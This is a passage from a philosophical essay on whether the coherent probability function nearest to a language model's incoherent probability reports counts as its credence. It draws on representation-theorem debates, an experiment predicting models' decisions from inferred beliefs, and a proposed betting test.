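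An interpretationist can reply that this confuses a credence with our estimate of it. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature again may revise her estimate, but measuring the temperature doesn't change it. Likewise, the fourth report is more evidence about a state that was there from the start. This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it abandons the claim that the nearest coherent set is the credence. The projection becomes one way to estimate the credence, and we have to ask whether it is a good one.

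In this case there is some reason to doubt that the nearest coherent probability function is what the model believes. If the model got 0.5 by subtracting 0.4 from 0.9, any mistake in the 0.4 also affects the 0.5. The L2 projection treats the two reports as separate pieces of evidence, so it counts the mistake twice and moves its estimate for both from 0.30 back up to 0.32.

The interpretationist could also say that the credence in wind is vague, and that the only fact is that it lies between 0.2 and 0.4. All the values for wind in the table fall in this range. People's credences are probably vague too, and few of us could say whether we were 30 or 32 percent confident of wind. But if the model's credence is vague, no single projection is what the model believes, and an investigator who reports a projection to two decimal places as the model's belief is claiming more precision than the belief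 has.

### Does a coherent representation reveal a belief?

*Measurement of Subjective Probability* divides accounts of what credences measure into epistemic accounts, which start from relations among beliefs, and decision-theoretic accounts, which start from how beliefs and desires combine to produce choices. Both often use representation theorems. In the decision-theoretic version, if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function that, together with a scale of how much she values each outcome, ranks her options by expected value in the order she prefers them. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

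Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the probability function a representation theorem derives from an agent's preferences need not give her credences. They note that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how to, yet he still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem would assign him the same credences as before the blow, although they no longer describe his state of mind.

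Lewis's followers might deny that Holmes could be in such a state, because nothing he does reveals it. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this denial assumes a connection between beliefs, desires and preferences that the theorem doesn't provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* gives the milder reply that the theorem may not prove that the agent has these credences, but they seem to be the best explanation of her preferences. That seems right for an agent whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions exactly. This reasoning gives much less support to the coherent approximation, because incoherent reports don't meet those conditions, and a coherent state explains them only if we also assume that the agent made mistakes.

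Meacham and Weisberg discuss a view very close to the claim that the coherent approximation is the credence. On this view, people's preferences nearly meet the theorem's conditions, and the probability functions for nearby sets of preferences approximate their credences. Meacham and Weisberg object that the view is true of anyone if the approximation can be loose enough. To be interesting, it has to describe people better than other equally simple theories. They think it doesn't, because psychologists' models of choice predict human preferences more accurately, though they acknowledge that some researchers disagree. The same standard applies to a language model, because we can always compute the coherent set nearest to its reports, even if those reports are random numbers.

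After his proposal about coherent subsets, Zynda pointed out that the same preferences also fit credences that are not probabilities. For example, multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1 gives a scale from 1 to 10 on which the credences in a statement and its negation always add up to 11. An agent with these credences and a suitably altered rule for making choices has exactly the same preferences as the original agent. Zynda concluded that only the features common to all such representations are real, and these include little more than which events the agent considers more likely than others.

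On Zynda's view, many of the violations in earlier sections disappear. A model that reports 0.7 for a statement and 0.31 for its negation ranks the two in the same order as one that reports 0.7 and 0.3, so both models may believe the same thing. The weather reports are still incoherent, since they rank "rain and wind" above "wind", and no probability function does that.

Meacham and Weisberg think the view leaves out too much. If it were right, we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing is much more likely than another, or that one person is more confident than another. In their example, someone has to stake a prize on one of two statements. Choosing between "2 + 2 = 4" and "George W. Bush is an alien" takes no thought, but choosing between "Bush is an alien" and "Dick Cheney is an alien" takes more. The size of the gap between credences seems to explain the difference.

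Konek has developed another form of interpretationism, epistemic interpretivism, in a study of accounts based on comparisons such as "X is at least as likely as Y". These accounts don't have to infer beliefs from preferences. But an account that requires some probability function to match every comparison can't assign the weather model a credence function, because the model ranks "both" above "wind".

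In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject defining credence by preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely things are but no preferences. If such a monk is possible, credences can't consist in patterns of choice. They propose to treat credence as a basic concept, which we can clarify by its connections with choice, evidence and chance but can't reduce to any of them. Someone who accepts this needn't attribute coherent credences to a model just because coherent ones are easier to interpret. But she does need some other reason to say that the model has credences at all, and most of the evidence we have is about its outputs.

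### Mistakes that explain what the model does

A coherent attribution can also remove the mistakes that explain a model's choices. Suppose an investigator offers the weather model a £1 ticket on wind for 25 pence and a £1 ticket on both for 35 pence. If its credences match its reports, it will decline the ticket on wind and buy the ticket on both. If it has the coherent credences instead, 0.3 in each, it will do the opposite. So if the model acts in line with its reports, the coherent attribution gets both choices wrong.

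The same problem arises with people who say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The natural explanation of their answer, and of any bets they make on it, is that they find the conjunction more probable. If we say they have equal credences in the two statements, we have to explain their behaviour in some other way.

Staffel's idea that people can approach coherence by degrees requires that people can actually have incoherent credences. If a person's credences were always the coherent set nearest to her reports, they would already be coherent, and she could improve only her reporting. Meacham and Weisberg object similarly to identifying credences with the probability function from a representation theorem. On that view, everyone who had credences would automatically obey the rules of decision theory, so there would be no point in asking whether they should.

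Interpretationists have two replies. One is to attribute coherent credences together with a specific mistake, as when someone knows how to add but forgets to carry a digit. A model might have a credence of 0.3 in both wind and "rain and wind", but overestimate probabilities whenever it reads the word "and". This would explain the ticket purchases as well as the reports. But predictions of what the model will do then depend mostly on the assumed mistake, and we need evidence for it beyond the reports it was meant to explain, such as the model overestimating other conjunctions too.

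The other reply is that different beliefs guide the model in different situations. Lewis explained an inconsistency in his own beliefs this way in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said that his beliefs had been divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, and that he never used all three beliefs at once.

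This reply suits language models well, since their answers conflict far more often across separate chats than within one. Each chat could have its own coherent credences, which would conflict only with those of other chats. But if every question had its own fragment, any set of reports between 0 and 1 would count as coherent, and the reply could explain anything. To avoid this, the fragments have to be few, and we need to be able to predict which one the model will use for a given prompt.

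Treating the reports themselves as the model's credences is no simpler. Qwen's two readouts gave different probabilities for the same statements, so both can't be its credences in those statements. It also seems wrong to say that a model's credence changes whenever random sampling produces a slightly different number. It is more plausible that the credences are the averages of repeated reports and can be incoherent, but this still assumes that the readout isn't systematically biased.

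### Fitting one belief to sixteen responses

We can also look for the state that best predicts what a model does, without assuming that it matches a report. Smolin and Wilder did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They start from Goldstein and Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

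They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of case. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and for each case Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 responses:

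- one numerical probability
- two multiple-choice answers about how likely the event is
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated threshold, such as screening if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent
- four bets, such as gaining 4 points if the patient has the disease and losing 1 point otherwise
- four decisions with stated costs, such as a missed case being four times as bad as an unnecessary test

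In each of the last three examples, someone who wants the best average result should say yes when the probability is at least 20 percent.

For each case, the method estimates a single number z between 0 and 1, representing the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies randomly around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the log odds that the model says yes are α + β × (log odds of z), where β is positive, so a higher z makes a yes more likely. Without such a restriction, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would not be evidence that z represents a belief.

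The threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no depends on α and β. Suppose β is 3 and the threshold is 0.2, which makes α about 4.16. The model then answers yes 8 percent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 83 percent of the time when z is 0.3. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from one group of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

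For the strongest models, the method's predictions also held on kinds of decision and subjects it had not been fitted to. For instance, after being fitted to thresholds and costs in two subjects, it could predict bets in the third. This is stronger evidence than a good fit on familiar questions, because the method could not have learned the peculiarities of each new prompt.

For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90 percent of the improvement over guessing that Smolin and Wilder got by inferring z from all the other responses. For example, if guessing ordered 50 percent of pairs correctly, the full method 90 percent, and the stated probability alone 87 percent, the share would be 37/40, or 92.5 percent. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer predictor.

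This result shows that the stated probabilities put cases in nearly the right order, but not that the numbers are right. A model that always reported half its real credence would rank the cases just as well. The method can't detect such an error from the reports, because it assumes that the stated probability equals z on average. The decisions provide a partial check. If the model had a credence of 0.4 but reported 0.2, it would say yes when the threshold was 33 percent, and the fitted threshold would be well below the one in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to those in its prompts. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the framing and were often higher for bets than for equivalent decisions.

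Some of the predictive success could come from the cases instead of the models. For example, any sensible set of answers would agree that an elderly patient with diabetes is a candidate for screening. A second experiment helps rule this out as the whole explanation. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, then asked new questions after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started from. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, a difference that the patient's features can't explain.

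The experiment also partly supports treating each chat as having its own beliefs. Answers reached through different reasoning still predicted one another to some extent, so copies of a model seem to share some beliefs and form others within each conversation.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They add that people's beliefs and desires may not determine their choices in a simple way either. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of people who know cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Predicting choices from a single number is therefore a demanding test in one way, because a creature with real credences could fail it.

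### Does a language model have credences at all?

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy. It should generally be right about things the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence. It should respect the logical relations between statements.
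- Uniformity. It should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use. The model should rely on it to produce its outputs.

They argue that none of these is enough without the others. The coherent approximation meets the coherence condition however the model works, because the investigator has made it coherent. Coherence is evidence that a state is a belief only if the state could have turned out incoherent. Projection also improves the total accuracy score over the event set, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that we have found a belief either. Use remains the hardest condition to meet. An investigator can compute 0.3 for wind on her own laptop, and this gives us no reason to think that the model uses any such number.

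In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street address the prior question of whether researchers who say that a model is 80 percent confident mean to describe a real state or are speaking loosely. They think researchers generally mean to describe a real state. They consider it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They warn that even if models have credences, most statements about them could be false, because the usual methods (asking for a number, counting how often sampled answers agree, and reading the probabilities of output words) may not track them.

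Unreliable measurements therefore don't show that there is no credence to find, just as a broken thermometer doesn't show that a room has no temperature. Anyone defending that view would have to show that no single state explains a model's answers and choices, even within one conversation and after allowing for errors in the readout. This is believable for some models and questions, given the effects of irrelevant remarks and the differences between readouts. The results for the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder count against it as a general claim, if we accept predicting behaviour as a good test of belief.

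### How to test the coherent approximation

Smolin and Wilder's results don't show whether the coherent approximation is what the model believes, because each of their cases has only one uncertain event. If z is the belief that a patient has kidney disease, the method takes 1 − z as the belief that she doesn't, so the inferred beliefs are always coherent. A similar test of the coherent approximation would need several linked events in each case.

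For example, an investigator could use many weather forecasts with different evidence. In separate chats, the model would give probabilities for rain, wind, both, and rain without wind. In other chats, it would decide whether to buy tickets on the same events at various prices. She would use some forecasts to learn how the model turns credences into purchases, as Smolin and Wilder did for their decisions. For the remaining forecasts, she would compare how well four sets of numbers predict the purchases:

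- the model's reports, averaged over repeated chats
- the nearest coherent set, computed separately for each distance
- hidden credences fitted to its responses without requiring coherence
- hidden credences fitted in the same way but required to be coherent

Tickets priced between a report and its coherent replacement, such as the ticket on wind for 25 pence, matter most because the reports and the projection imply opposite predictions about whether the model will buy them. Both imply that the model will buy a ticket on wind for 10 pence.

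With only one report per event, the nearest coherent set could predict purchases better than the reports do even if the model's credences were incoherent, because combining related reports tends to cancel out random errors. The investigator should therefore repeat the comparison using averages of more and more reports per event. If the coherent set loses its advantage, it was only reducing noise. If it still predicts purchases better than the average reports do, that would be good evidence that the model has coherent credences but consistently misreports them.

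The investigator could also test predictions about questions she hasn't yet asked. For rain without wind, the L2 projection of the first three weather reports predicts 0.6, but the model reported 0.5, as simple subtraction would suggest. A single answer like this could come from arithmetic rather than belief, so she would also want to see whether the model buys a ticket on rain without wind for 55 pence.
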